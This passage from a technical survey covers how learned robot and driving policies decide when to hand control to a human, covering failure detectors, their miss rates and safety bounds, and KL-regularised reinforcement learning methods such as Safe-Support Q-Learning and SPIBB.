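On three simulated walking and running robots, LazyDAgger needed 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues also tested both handover rules on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a cloth. The robot succeeded in eight of ten trials with LazyDAgger's rule and two of ten with SafeDAgger's. Across the ten trials, LazyDAgger's rule led to fewer switches (21 versus 53) and slightly more human actions (43 versus 34), but the human acted in stretches long enough to get the cloth past the difficult stages.

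In both of LazyDAgger's failed trials, the robot did not ask for help even though its action was far from the human's. Hysteresis can't prevent such failures because it only takes effect once a handover has begun.

### Novelty, risk and a budget

ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), addresses the bottleneck problem by estimating the chance of failure directly. It hands over control if either novelty or risk is too high. Novelty is the variance of an ensemble's actions, much like doubt in EnsembleDAgger. Risk is 1 − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) estimates the probability that the primary policy will reach its goal after taking action a in state s, with later success counting for somewhat less. The algorithm learns Q from earlier runs, so it needs to know which of them reached the goal.

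Measuring risk, unlike measuring deviation, lets an agent distinguish a robot gripper's harmless detour through empty space from a tiny error that ruins a grasp. However, Hoque and colleagues argue that a learned risk estimate is reliable only near the states it was trained on, which is why high novelty alone triggers a handover.

The user sets a budget, the share of time steps on which the robot may ask for help. With a budget of 1%, the threshold for each signal is the 99th percentile of that signal's values in states the robot has already visited. This avoids manual tuning, but it ties the thresholds to the human's available time rather than to the danger. Given the same budget, a reliable robot and a reckless one would start with the same request rate. The budget also applies to each signal separately. In the main experiment, novelty triggered handovers on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%,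 for a total of nearly twice the 1% budget.

In that experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Hoque and colleagues tested each trained policy alone and then with handovers.

| Method | Successes alone (of 100) | Successes with handovers (of 20) | Human actions per successful training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 19.8 |
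| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 12 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 | 7.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger did best, and removing either signal reduced its successes by 24. However, its human supervisor took more than twice as many actions per episode as under HG-DAgger or SafeDAgger, so some of the advantage may come from extra training data. With handovers, LazyDAgger succeeded 11 times and SafeDAgger 17, so LazyDAgger's result with the cloth doesn't carry over to every task.

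Ten volunteers then each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session on average and interrupted the volunteer 7.9 times. With SafeDAgger, they completed 3.0 tasks and interrupted 22.1 times.

### One bend, three rules

The three main signals can lead to different decisions in the same state. Suppose a car enters a bend that is tighter than it looks, with a wide paved strip on the outside. Five networks steer at −0.22, −0.21, −0.20, −0.19 and −0.18, and the car uses their average, −0.20. The reference policy would steer at −0.30. The thresholds are 0.0025 for the deviation, 0.001 for the variance and 0.05 for the risk. Suppose at first that all predictions are accurate.

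The deviation is 0.10² = 0.01, so a predicted-error rule hands over control, but an ensemble rule does not because the variance is only 0.0002. If the paved strip leaves plenty of room to recover, the risk may be 0.02, in which case a risk rule doesn't hand over either.

Two changes to the scene, with invented numbers again, give different answers.

| Scene | Predicted error | Ensemble disagreement | Risk |
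|---|---|---|---|
| Tight bend, paved strip outside | 0.01: hand over | 0.0002: continue | 0.02: continue |
| Same bend, barrier outside | 0.01: hand over | 0.0002: continue | 0.40: hand over |
| Straight, empty road with a new red surface | 0: continue | 0.0032: hand over | 0.02: continue |

With the barrier in place, the ensemble rule misses a serious danger. All five networks learned from the same recordings, in which similar-looking bends were gentler, so they make the same mistake. Low variance means only that the networks gave similar answers, which can all be wrong.

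On the red road, the networks steer at −0.08, −0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.08. Their variance is high because none of them was trained on a red surface. But their average is exactly right and there is nothing to hit, so the handover wastes the human's time.

Risk does best in the table because we assume its estimate is accurate, so the table doesn't show that risk is the best signal in general. On an unfamiliar surface, a learned risk estimate and a predicted deviation are both guesses. If the red surface were slippery, the risk estimate of 0.02 could be badly wrong, and the ensemble's false alarm would instead be a useful warning.

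### Policies with several good options

Ensembles have another weakness when there are several good ways to do a task. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, some networks may go left and others right. The variance is then high even though the state is familiar and either choice would work.

The problem became more pressing with diffusion policies, which many robots now use because they can represent several options at once. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and turns them step by step into a sequence of actions. In training, the algorithm adds noise to recorded actions, and the network learns to remove it. The training loss measures the network's error in removing that noise.

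*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) uses this loss as the handover signal. The robot plans an action sequence, and the algorithm computes the loss for that plan as if it were a training example. Plans to pass on the left and plans to pass on the right both resemble recorded plans, so both should give a low loss. The robot typically asks for help if the loss exceeds the 99th percentile of the training losses on two steps in a row.

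Lee and colleagues compared three signals on simulated tasks, using policies that succeeded about half the time. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of failed runs in which the robot asked for help, and the second is the share of successful runs in which it asked unnecessarily.

| Task | Diff-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% / 23% | 81% / 69% | 95% / 79% |
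| Pushing a block, one reference policy | 83% / 8% | 100% / 89% | 100% / 98% |
| Pushing a block, two reference policies | 100% / 48% | 29% / 10% | 58% / 34% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% / 18% | 22% / 73% | 26% / 69% |

With one reference policy for pushing, EnsembleDAgger caught every failure only because it asked for help in nearly every run. With the two reference policies in the third row, which turned the block in opposite directions, it missed 71% of the failures. Lee and colleagues suggest that the networks then differed so much on the training data that unfamiliar states no longer stood out. All three methods used the same percentile settings, so tuning each one separately might have narrowed the gap. Even Diff-DAgger missed about a third of the failures on the charger-plugging task.

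### Thresholds that adapt

A threshold based on old data can also go out of date, for instance when the human starts doing the task differently. ConformalDAgger, a method from *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024), adjusts the robot's uncertainty while the robot works. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses past errors to size an interval so that it contains the right answer a chosen share of the time.

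The robot places an interval of half-width q around its own action. Whenever the human supplies an action, the algorithm checks whether that action lies inside the interval and updates q:

new q = old q + (γ/p) × (err − α)

Here err is 1 if the human's action was outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it was inside (a hit), α is the target share of misses, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving the human's action at that step. With γ = 0.01, p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, a miss raises q by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so q settles where about one action in ten falls outside the interval. The robot asks for help when the interval becomes wider than a threshold.

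In one simulation, a robot carried a cup to the human's preferred place, and the human then changed that preference. The human's share of the actions rose from about 20% to about 60% under ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% under EnsembleDAgger. The ensemble had learned the old destination, so its networks could all predict the same wrong place. The two methods performed about equally well when the human's preference stayed the same or when only the robot's starting position changed.

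Zhao and colleagues prove that the share of misses approaches α in the long run, without assumptions about the sequence of states, but they point out that real deployments are finite. The share is also an average, so all the misses could occur in the same dangerous bend. The width of the interval depends on past errors and not on the current image, so it can't signal a new hazard before the human's actions have revealed a mistake. Zhao and colleagues tuned the threshold for asking by hand.

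### Failure prediction for general-purpose robot models

Since 2025, much of the work has concerned vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They can attempt tasks they weren't trained on, but their success rates fall from 80–90% on familiar tasks to 30–60% on new ones, according to *SAFE* (2025). Novelty is a poor signal for these models to hand over control, because every new task would trigger a handover.

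SAFE instead trains a small network to predict failure from the robot model's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before it produces an action. It trains on complete runs labelled as successes or failures, so no one needs to mark when a run went wrong. But the method does need failures, and its real-robot experiment used 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. Collecting that many is reasonable only when failures do little harm, such as dropping a cup, which rules out crashing cars.

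The paper's main measure is the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. On unseen tasks in simulation, the better version of SAFE averaged 78.0%, against 73.9% for the best alternative, which measured how close the features were to those of earlier successes and failures. Methods based on the model's confidence in its own output reached at most 61.6%, so a robot model can evidently be confident while it is failing.

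SAFE sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction from successful runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a simpler version that takes the highest score in each calibration run and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of these scores. SAFE's threshold varies during a run. If the method's assumptions hold, a new successful run triggers a false alarm with probability at most α. One assumption is that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which is doubtful for a new task. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many failures the alarm misses.

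A small α can still mean a lot of interruptions. Suppose a robot succeeds in 980 of 1,000 runs. With α = 0.1, the guarantee allows about 98 false alarms. Even if the detector caught all 20 failures, about five alarms in six would be false.

A late alarm may be useless, and researchers disagree about how early SAFE gives its warnings. The SAFE paper reports that it can detect failures early in a run, potentially before they happen. *ActProbe* (2026) shows an example in which SAFE raised no alarm until the failure occurred. ActProbe predicts failure from the robot's planned movements alone and reports a 9.0% lead in ROC-AUC for early detection on unseen tasks. *ReAP* (2026) likewise predicts the risk of an action rather than recognising visible failures, much like the state-action safety policy that Zhang and Cho suggested.

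*SAFECAST* (2026) found that detectors like SAFE can warn late or not at all when the scene or the instruction's wording differs from the calibration data. Training on deliberately altered scenes and instructions made detection more reliable, and altering both together helped more than altering either alone.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no recorded failures. It measures how far the robot's internal features are from the training data and how much its successive plans contradict each other. It can miss a robot that confidently stops halfway or ignores its instruction, because the robot's features look normal and its plans are consistent. The paper warns against relying on the detector alone around people, and leaves human takeover after an alarm, as in SafeDAgger, to future work.

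## How much safety does an accurate error predictor guarantee?

Zhang and Cho argue that SafeDAgger inherits much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if the threshold τ rises gradually during training, but they do not prove that it prevents crashes. Once τ exceeds every deviation, SafeDAgger becomes DAgger with the primary policy driving all the time.

### Raising the threshold

At that point every state has the label "safe", so an accurate safety policy never hands over control, and the car is as exposed as under DAgger. By then the primary policy should be better than DAgger's first attempts, but the argument includes no standard for how good it must be before τ may rise.

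Ross and colleagues prove DAgger's guarantee for an algorithm that labels every state it visits. SafeDAgger labels only flagged states, and at this limit no states are flagged, so the primary policy would stop receiving new examples. Labelling every state would make the proof apply, but it would also require the queries that SafeDAgger avoids.

If τ is close to 0, almost every state counts as unsafe and the reference policy does nearly all the driving. The car is then about as safe as the reference policy, but the new data come from states the reference policy visits, as in behaviour cloning. DAgger's proof requires the reference policy's share of the driving, averaged over all rounds, to approach zero. The convergence guarantee therefore needs a high τ, which weakens the protection.

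Zhang and Cho kept the threshold τ fixed and found that the reference policy's share still fell. If the primary policy eventually stayed within τ everywhere, handovers would end. Three rounds in one simulator make this plausible but don't prove it.

### A simple bound

With τ fixed, one can instead ask how much more often the primary and safety policies together would crash than the reference policy alone. The performance difference lemma gives a simple answer. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) contains a short proof and credits the lemma to Kakade and Langford (2002). The lemma expresses the difference between two policies' total results as a sum over single steps. Each step contributes the change in the expected result if the first policy chooses that one action and the second policy takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues' proof of the uTε bound uses the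 same idea.

The following bound is an illustration and does not come from the SafeDAgger papers. Suppose an episode lasts at most T steps and ends at the first crash. At each step, one of three things happens:

- The safety policy hands over. The reference policy acts, so the step adds no risk.
- The primary policy acts, and its steering is within √τ of the reference policy's. Assume that a steering difference of one unit for one step, followed by the reference policy, raises the crash probability by at most L, and that smaller differences add proportionally less. The step then adds at most L√τ.
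- The primary policy acts with a larger error, which the safety policy has missed. The step adds at most 1. Let p be the probability of such a miss, averaged over the T steps.

Adding up the steps gives

added crash probability ≤ T(L√τ + p)

Zhang and Cho's simulator runs at 30 commands per second, so T = 1,000 steps is about 33 seconds of driving. Missed errors then contribute as follows.

| p | One missed error per | Limit on the added crash probability, Tp |
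|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 33 seconds | 100% (no information) |
| 0.0001 | 5.6 minutes | 10% |
| 0.00001 | 56 minutes | 1% |

The bound is pessimistic because it counts every missed error as a crash. If a miss raised the crash probability by at most 0.01, p = 0.001 would keep this term at 1%. But where every miss is fatal, the bound is fairly close. A constant risk of 0.001 per step gives about a 63% chance of a crash within 1,000 steps.

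A safety policy can be accurate in the usual sense and still leave p far above 0.00001. Here p is the share of steps on which the primary policy errs, multiplied by the share of those errors that the safety policy misses. In Zhang and Cho's initial recordings, 22.3% of frames were unsafe. At that rate, a safety policy that caught 99% of the errors would give p ≈ 0.002, and the bound would guarantee nothing. To reach 0.00001, the safety policy could miss only one unsafe frame in about 22,000. If a better primary policy erred on 1% of frames, the safety policy could miss one in 1,000 of those errors.

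The small errors that the threshold allows also add up. With √τ = 0.05, as in the driving experiment, their term is 1,000 × 0.05 × L = 50L. To keep this term to at most 1%, L must be at most 0.0002. A steering error of one unit, half the full range, lasting a thirtieth of a second could then raise the crash probability by at most 0.02 percentage points. That limit is plausible on a wide, empty road but doubtful at high speed beside a barrier.

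### Related theorems

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) proves a similar bound for a person who supervises a learning driver. Its measure of risk discounts later failures by a factor γ, so 1/(1−γ) replaces T. Missed interventions contribute κ/(1−γ), where κ is an upper limit on the rate at which the human fails to stop an unsafe action. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.001, this is 0.1. The theorem assumes that the limit κ holds in every state, which is stricter than limiting the average over the states visited. The bound also has terms for the human's own unsafe actions, whose rate is ε. The printed theorem has ε² in the last of these terms, but the proof gives ε, which is larger.

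*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method whose safety bound has no term for missed errors. The agent may act only if the reference policy would choose the same action with at least a set probability. Suppose this minimum is 10% and the reference policy acts unsafely at most 1% of the time. If the list of actions is finite, no unsafe action can pass the test, because the reference policy would have to choose it at least 10% of the time. The bound depends on the reference policy's failure rate and on how permissive the test is. But the test needs the reference policy's action probabilities at every step, which a program can supply and a person cannot. SafeDAgger avoids these queries by predicting errors, but it can miss some.

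### Missed errors in unfamiliar states

The value of p must hold on the states that the combined policy visits. A test on recordings of the reference policy's driving can badly underestimate it. Suppose the safety policy catches every error in the middle of the lane, but the car is well off course in one step out of a thousand. If the primary policy always errs there and the safety policy misses a tenth of those errors, p is 0.0001, which is ten times the limit for a 1% risk.

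Missed errors also tend to cluster. After a miss, the primary policy stays in control and may take the car further from the training data, where the next prediction is less reliable. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a similar pattern in driving models that overfit familiar scenes. Their unsafe decisions concentrate in scenes where the same hazard appears with different objects and layouts.

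Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a failure predictor on altered camera images. They trained a simple classifier on the internal features of OpenVLA, a robot model, to recognise the steps just before a failure. The training images had a black rectangle over part of the scene, which cut the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. On failed runs with the same kind of image, the classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.97. This fell to 0.69 when the researchers shifted the camera image instead. Even the 0.97 is inflated, because the training and test runs shared tasks and starting positions. The classifier also raised 3.3 warnings per run on unaltered images, and lowering its threshold to catch more failures would interrupt the robot even more often.

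However, a ROC-AUC is different from a miss rate. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured miss rates directly for a fixed monitor as the policy improved. The monitor, a vision-language model, judged from one image whether a simulated robot arm had placed a cube in a tray. The study focused on "hovers", in which the arm still held the cube above the tray floor.

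| | Without training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Runs ending in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the monitor missed | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Runs ending in a missed hover | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The monitor missed a larger share of the remaining hovers because more of them were below the tray's rim, which can hide the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, it missed 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Training used only successes that the simulator confirmed, so it did not reward the robot for fooling the monitor. About half of the increase also appeared when the researchers refitted the policy to all its attempts, successful or not.

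This monitor judges finished attempts and doesn't trigger handovers, but the quantity in the last row of the table plays the same role as p. That quantity fell by a factor of about six, while hovers fell by a factor of nine. A better primary policy can therefore make the system safer even as its monitor gets worse at catching errors, though by less than the success rate suggests.

### Retraining and calibration

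SafeDAgger's retraining after each round should keep the safety policy up to date with the primary policy, but the algorithm never labels the errors that the safety policy missed. A falling share of handovers doesn't show that retraining has worked, because the primary policy may be making fewer errors or the safety policy may be missing more of them. In Zhang and Cho's experiment, the primary policy drove perfect laps without help, which suggests that it did make fewer errors. Retraining also needs a reference policy that the algorithm can query at will, and *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) gives this requirement as its reason for not using SafeDAgger.

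Each retraining changes p, so engineers would have to measure it again. To show with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.00001, they would need about 300,000 independent steps without a miss. Less than three hours of driving yields that many frames, but successive frames are nearly identical and so not independent, which means the test would have to be much longer. The reference policy would also have to supply an action for every frame.

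Conformal calibration could in principle limit the miss rate, but most failure detectors are calibrated on successful runs, which limits only false alarms. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and Worbis, 2025) raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its actions are also uncertain. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, but the detector misses any failure that only one signal reveals.

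*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a guarantee on detecting failures would also require failed runs. The standard conformal method needs at least 999 recorded failures to limit misses to one failure in 1,000, and nobody can collect that many crashes safely. SafeDAgger has an advantage because it only has to catch large deviations, and ordinary recordings contain thousands of them. But the guarantee assumes that new frames resemble the calibration frames. Mahato and Ren warn that the guarantee may not hold when successive steps depend on one another or conditions change after deployment, and both are normal in driving.

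### Distance and danger

Even a perfect prediction of the deviation limits the danger only if L is small. A single L must cover every state, so it is set by the state where deviating is most dangerous. For SafeDAgger's measure of deviation, there may be no such L, because a failure to brake can cause a crash even when the measured deviation is zero.

Including the brake would not solve the whole problem, because similar paths can end differently depending on timing, relative speed and the shape of the road (*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, 2026). Distances between the actions of an ensemble's members also predict failure unreliably. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* compared these distances with failure rates across ten tasks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, was 0.50, 0.33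 and −0.12 for three robot models.

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) replaces distance with expected reward. The reference policy takes over only if the agent's action would lower the expected future reward by more than a set amount, assuming that the reference policy drives afterwards. Each accepted action therefore lowers the expected reward by at most that amount, and the bound no longer depends on L. The bound on the gap to the reference policy grows with 1/(1−γ), compared with 1/(1−γ)² for a rule that compares actions. With γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 10,000. However, the theorem assumes that the expected rewards are exact. In practice the agent has to learn them, and if it overrates a dangerous action, it again misses the error.

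### Late handovers

The bound also assumes that the reference policy takes over immediately. Suppose the safety policy is perfect and hands over to a human once a minute, but the human needs a second to react. If the primary policy errs throughout that second, 30 of every 1,800 frames are unsafe and uncorrected. This has the same effect on the bound as p ≈ 0.017, over 1,600 times the limit for a 1% risk. Li and colleagues found a delay between faulty actions and human interventions in their driving experiments.

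If the reference policy takes over too late, it may be unable to prevent a crash. Ciftci and colleagues calculated the states in which a crash is unavoidable for their simulated robot, which moves at a constant speed and can only steer. Once the robot is too close to an obstacle, even a perfect reference policy cannot turn it fast enough to avoid a collision.

Zhang and Cho tried predicting errors one second ahead, which could make up for the delay. But the safety policy must then also predict where the car and surrounding traffic will be, so it will probably miss more errors. For driving, *SRP* (2026) counts a warning only if it comes before the failure and within a set time window, which is two seconds in its main comparison. *SRP* sets the alarm thresholds for that comparison on the test routes, so the results don't show how well a threshold chosen beforehand would work.

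A detector can also catch almost every failure but raise the alarm late. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a monitor that caught 99% of 77 simulated failures with 3% false alarms. Its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun. On a physical robot, where it was trained on at most 14 failures per task, its ROC-AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.99 in simulation.

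## How can reinforcement learning improve a learned policy while staying near it?

SafeDAgger and its successors train an agent to imitate a reference policy, so they give it no way to surpass that policy. With reinforcement learning, the agent can surpass it because it learns from the reward. To keep the agent near known behaviour, researchers subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent's policy departs from a behaviour policy, typically a clone trained on demonstrations.

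### The penalised objective

In each state, the agent chooses its action probabilities π to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π ‖ b)

Here b is the behaviour policy, Q(a) is the expected long-run value of action a, and KL(π ‖ b) is the KL divergence from π to b. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from b. Over a whole run, the agent maximises total reward minus λ times the divergence summed over all steps, so Q(a) also includes penalties from later steps.

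To find the best π, imagine shifting a little probability from one action to another. At the best policy no such shift can help, which means that Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/b(a)) must be the same for every action. If V is this common value, then π(a) = b(a) exp((Q(a) − V)/λ). The probabilities must add up to 1, so

π(a) = b(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ b(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

The agent multiplies each of the behaviour policy's probabilities by exp(Q/λ), then divides the results by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1. The highest value the objective can reach is V = λ ln Z.

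Suppose the behaviour policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and their values are 1, 2 and 5. With λ = 1, the products are 0.9 × e¹ ≈ 2.446, 0.099 × e² ≈ 0.732 and 0.001 × e⁵ ≈ 0.148. Dividing each by their sum, 3.326, gives the third row of the table.

| | Action A (value 1) | Action B (value 2) | Action C (value 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
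| λ = 2 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| λ = 1 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.65 |

Halving λ squares every factor exp(Q/λ), so the policy can change abruptly. When λ falls from 1 to 0.5, action C goes from a rare choice to the usual one.

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, used an early form of this objective to correct a statistical error. When an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Their algorithm therefore starts with a heavy penalty for departing from the initial policy and reduces it as data accumulate.

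Because the formula multiplies probabilities, an action with probability zero stays at zero, however valuable it is, and an action with a positive probability keeps one. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* that the best policy therefore has exactly the same support as the policy it is kept close to. The agent can make a bad action very rare but never rule it out, and a mistaken value can make a rare action common. If action C is a swerve that the demonstrator made once in a thousand times, and its value of 5 is a mistake, the agent at λ = 0.5 swerves 65% of the time.

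Small leftover probabilities of unsafe actions also add up over a long run. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) compares two ways to learn from a mixture of safe and unsafe recordings. One reweights single actions, and the other clones only the runs with no unsafe step. Reweighting needs a wider range of weights as runs get longer, while selecting whole runs works if some recorded runs are safe throughout.

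### Safe-Support Q-Learning

Many methods for safe reinforcement learning reduce how often the agent enters unsafe states during training. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) aim to prevent such visits entirely. They define a safe set of states and assume that the behaviour policy never leaves it. That policy doesn't have to perform well, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to learn the effects of different actions.

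The method modifies Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q from experience. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Ordinary Q-learning then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ × (the highest Q-value in s′)

where γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. This is risky when all the data come from safe states, because the agent never sees what an unsafe action leads to. If its guess for such an action is too high, the maximum selects that guess and the error spreads to earlier states.

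Lim and colleagues replace the maximum with V, the value of the penalised objective in s′. With the numbers in the table and λ = 1, the maximum is 5 but V is ln 3.326 ≈ 1.20. A rare action with a doubtful value therefore has little influence on the target. After learning the Q-values, the algorithm uses the formula above to derive a policy from them.

If the behaviour policy gives an action zero probability, the KL divergence can be infinite, so Lim and colleagues first mix the policy with a small share η of uniformly random choice. This weakens the link to the safe set because it gives forbidden actions some probability. Suppose the behaviour policy's probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and η is 0.03. After mixing, they are 0.883, 0.107 and 0.01. If the agent correctly gives the forbidden third action a low value, such as 0, the final policy at λ = 1 takes it about 0.3% of the time, but this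 rises to 32% if the agent wrongly gives it a value of 5.

According to the paper, this mixing does not affect safety, because the original behaviour policy collects the data. That is true during training, but the final policy comes from the mixed version, so it gives every action some probability.

The KL penalty affects only the quality and safety of the final policy, not safety during training. The behaviour policy chooses every action while the agent collects data, so training is exactly as safe as that policy. Training with ordinary Q-learning on the same data would be equally safe, and Lim and colleagues trained their comparison methods with the same behaviour policy.

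Everything therefore depends on having a behaviour policy that stays in the safe set. The paper describes two ways to get one:

- Engineers can write it by hand. In a small environment, they can list the unsafe actions in each state and give them probability zero. In a larger one, they train a neural network to imitate an existing controller and add some randomness. The agent can then collect its own data.
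- Supervised learning can fit it to recordings that contain no unsafe states. A policy fitted to safe data can still leave the safe set, because it may give some probability to actions that the recordings don't contain. Lim and colleagues acknowledge this, so they never let the fitted policy act during training. The agent learns only from the recordings.

The imitation network in the first approach has a similar problem. It is a clone with added noise, so its errors can compound. The paper assumes, but does not prove, that the network stays in the safe set.

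### Results on two small tasks

In FrozenLake, an agent on a four-by-four grid must avoid holes and earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. With both kinds of behaviour policy, Safe-Support Q-Learning and ordinary Q-learning found better policies than the one that had collected the data. Safe-Support Q-Learning learned faster, and its results varied less over five repetitions. It also gave lower values to squares near the holes.

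FrozenLake is easier than most tasks, however, because the agent never tried the unsafe actions, so their values stayed at zero, which is the worst possible score in the game. In a task where most rewards are negative, an untried action with a value of zero would look attractive. A neural network has no such default because it estimates the values of untried actions by generalising from others.

In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns a reward of 1 for each step, up to 500. An attempt ends if the pole leans more than 12 degrees, and Lim and colleagues count any lean beyond 9 degrees as unsafe. When the agent could only push left or right, their method reached the best possible performance with both kinds of behaviour policy, while most of the established methods in the comparison failed or were unstable. Their method also learned stably when the agent could vary the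 force and the behaviour policy imitated a hand-made controller.

To compare safety fairly, Lim and colleagues grouped policies saved during training by the reward they earned. Among policies that earned the full 500 points, theirs had the smallest maximum lean in every setting and the lowest share of episodes with a lean beyond 9 degrees in almost every setting. These figures describe the learned policies, so they don't test the assumption that the behaviour policy never leaves the safe set.

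Safe-Support Q-Learning did poorly when the force was variable and the behaviour policy was learned from recordings. The pole stayed fairly upright, but the agent was too cautious and earned little, and its Q-values no longer matched the rewards it received. Lim and colleagues blame the imperfectly learned behaviour policy. Some other methods did better because they generalised beyond the data, which Safe-Support Q-Learning is designed to avoid.

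### When the behaviour policy is a poor guess

Rudner, Lu and colleagues had already found a reason an imperfect behaviour policy can ruin learning, in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022). For continuous actions, such a policy usually outputs an average action and a standard deviation σ, which describes how much its actions vary. In states far from the demonstrations, the average is a guess, so σ ought to be large. Rudner and colleagues found that when neural networks are trained in the usual way, σ instead shrinks towards zero in those states.

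The penalty becomes very large when the behaviour policy's standard deviation, σ, is small. If two Gaussian policies have the same σ and their mean actions differ by d, the KL divergence between them is d²/(2σ²). For d = 0.1, this is 0.5 when σ is 0.1 and 50 when σ is 0.01. The penalty therefore pulls the agent hardest towards the behaviour policy in the states where that policy had the least training data.

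Rudner and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to open a door. They gave several behaviour policies the same average actions, which on their own succeeded about 80% of the time, and varied only how σ was calculated. When σ came from neural networks, including ensembles and networks with dropout, the trained agent succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. It succeeded almost every time when σ came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data. Setting a minimum value for σ was not enough to fix the problem with neural networks.

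This can explain only part of the CartPole result. Lim and colleagues tested two forms of the behaviour policy learned from recordings, and both did poorly, but one used the same σ in every state, so its σ could not collapse. The penalty still pulled the agent towards that policy's poor predictions in unfamiliar states. For variable force, the method also derives its final policy from randomly generated states instead of recorded ones. Some of the generated states may lie far from the data, where neither the behaviour policy nor the Q-values are reliable.

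### Improving on a baseline

Instead of a uniform penalty, an algorithm can copy the old policy exactly where data are scarce and optimise freely elsewhere. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, developed this method, known as SPIBB. It is a form of offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. The baseline is the policy that made the recordings. SPIBB works as follows:

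1. Count how often each action occurs in each state of the data.
2. If an action occurs fewer than N times in a state, keep the baseline's probability for it.
3. Give all the remaining probability in that state to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.
4. Re-estimate the values for the new policy, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

For example, the data might contain 1,000 visits to the state, with 900 uses of action A from the table, 99 of B and 1 of C. With N = 10, SPIBB keeps C's probability at 0.001 and gives the other 0.999 to B. The KL formula at λ = 0.5 would instead choose C most of the time, based on a single observation. SPIBB's test resembles EnsembleDAgger's, but it measures familiarity by counts rather than by disagreement between networks.

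SPIBB would also keep the probability of action C at 0.001 if its single use had ended badly. Laroche and colleagues tested a variant that can lower the probability of rare actions but never raise it. The variant did better in most experiments, although their guarantee does not cover it.

The guarantee for the main algorithm is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is no more than ζ below the baseline's. The return is the total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ, and

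ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − (estimated improvement)

Here V_max is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. A larger threshold N tightens the guarantee but makes the new policy copy the baseline in more places.

The formula requires far more data than the algorithm seems to need. One test environment was a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, where the return is at most 1 and γ is 0.95. With δ = 0.05 and N = 20, the first term is about 128, which is too large to be useful when returns lie between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require an N of about 33 million. Yet in the experiment, SPIBB with N = 20 avoided falling below the baseline and came close to the best possible policy when datasets were large. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) tries to reduce the data requirement by using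 known relations between the environment's transition probabilities.

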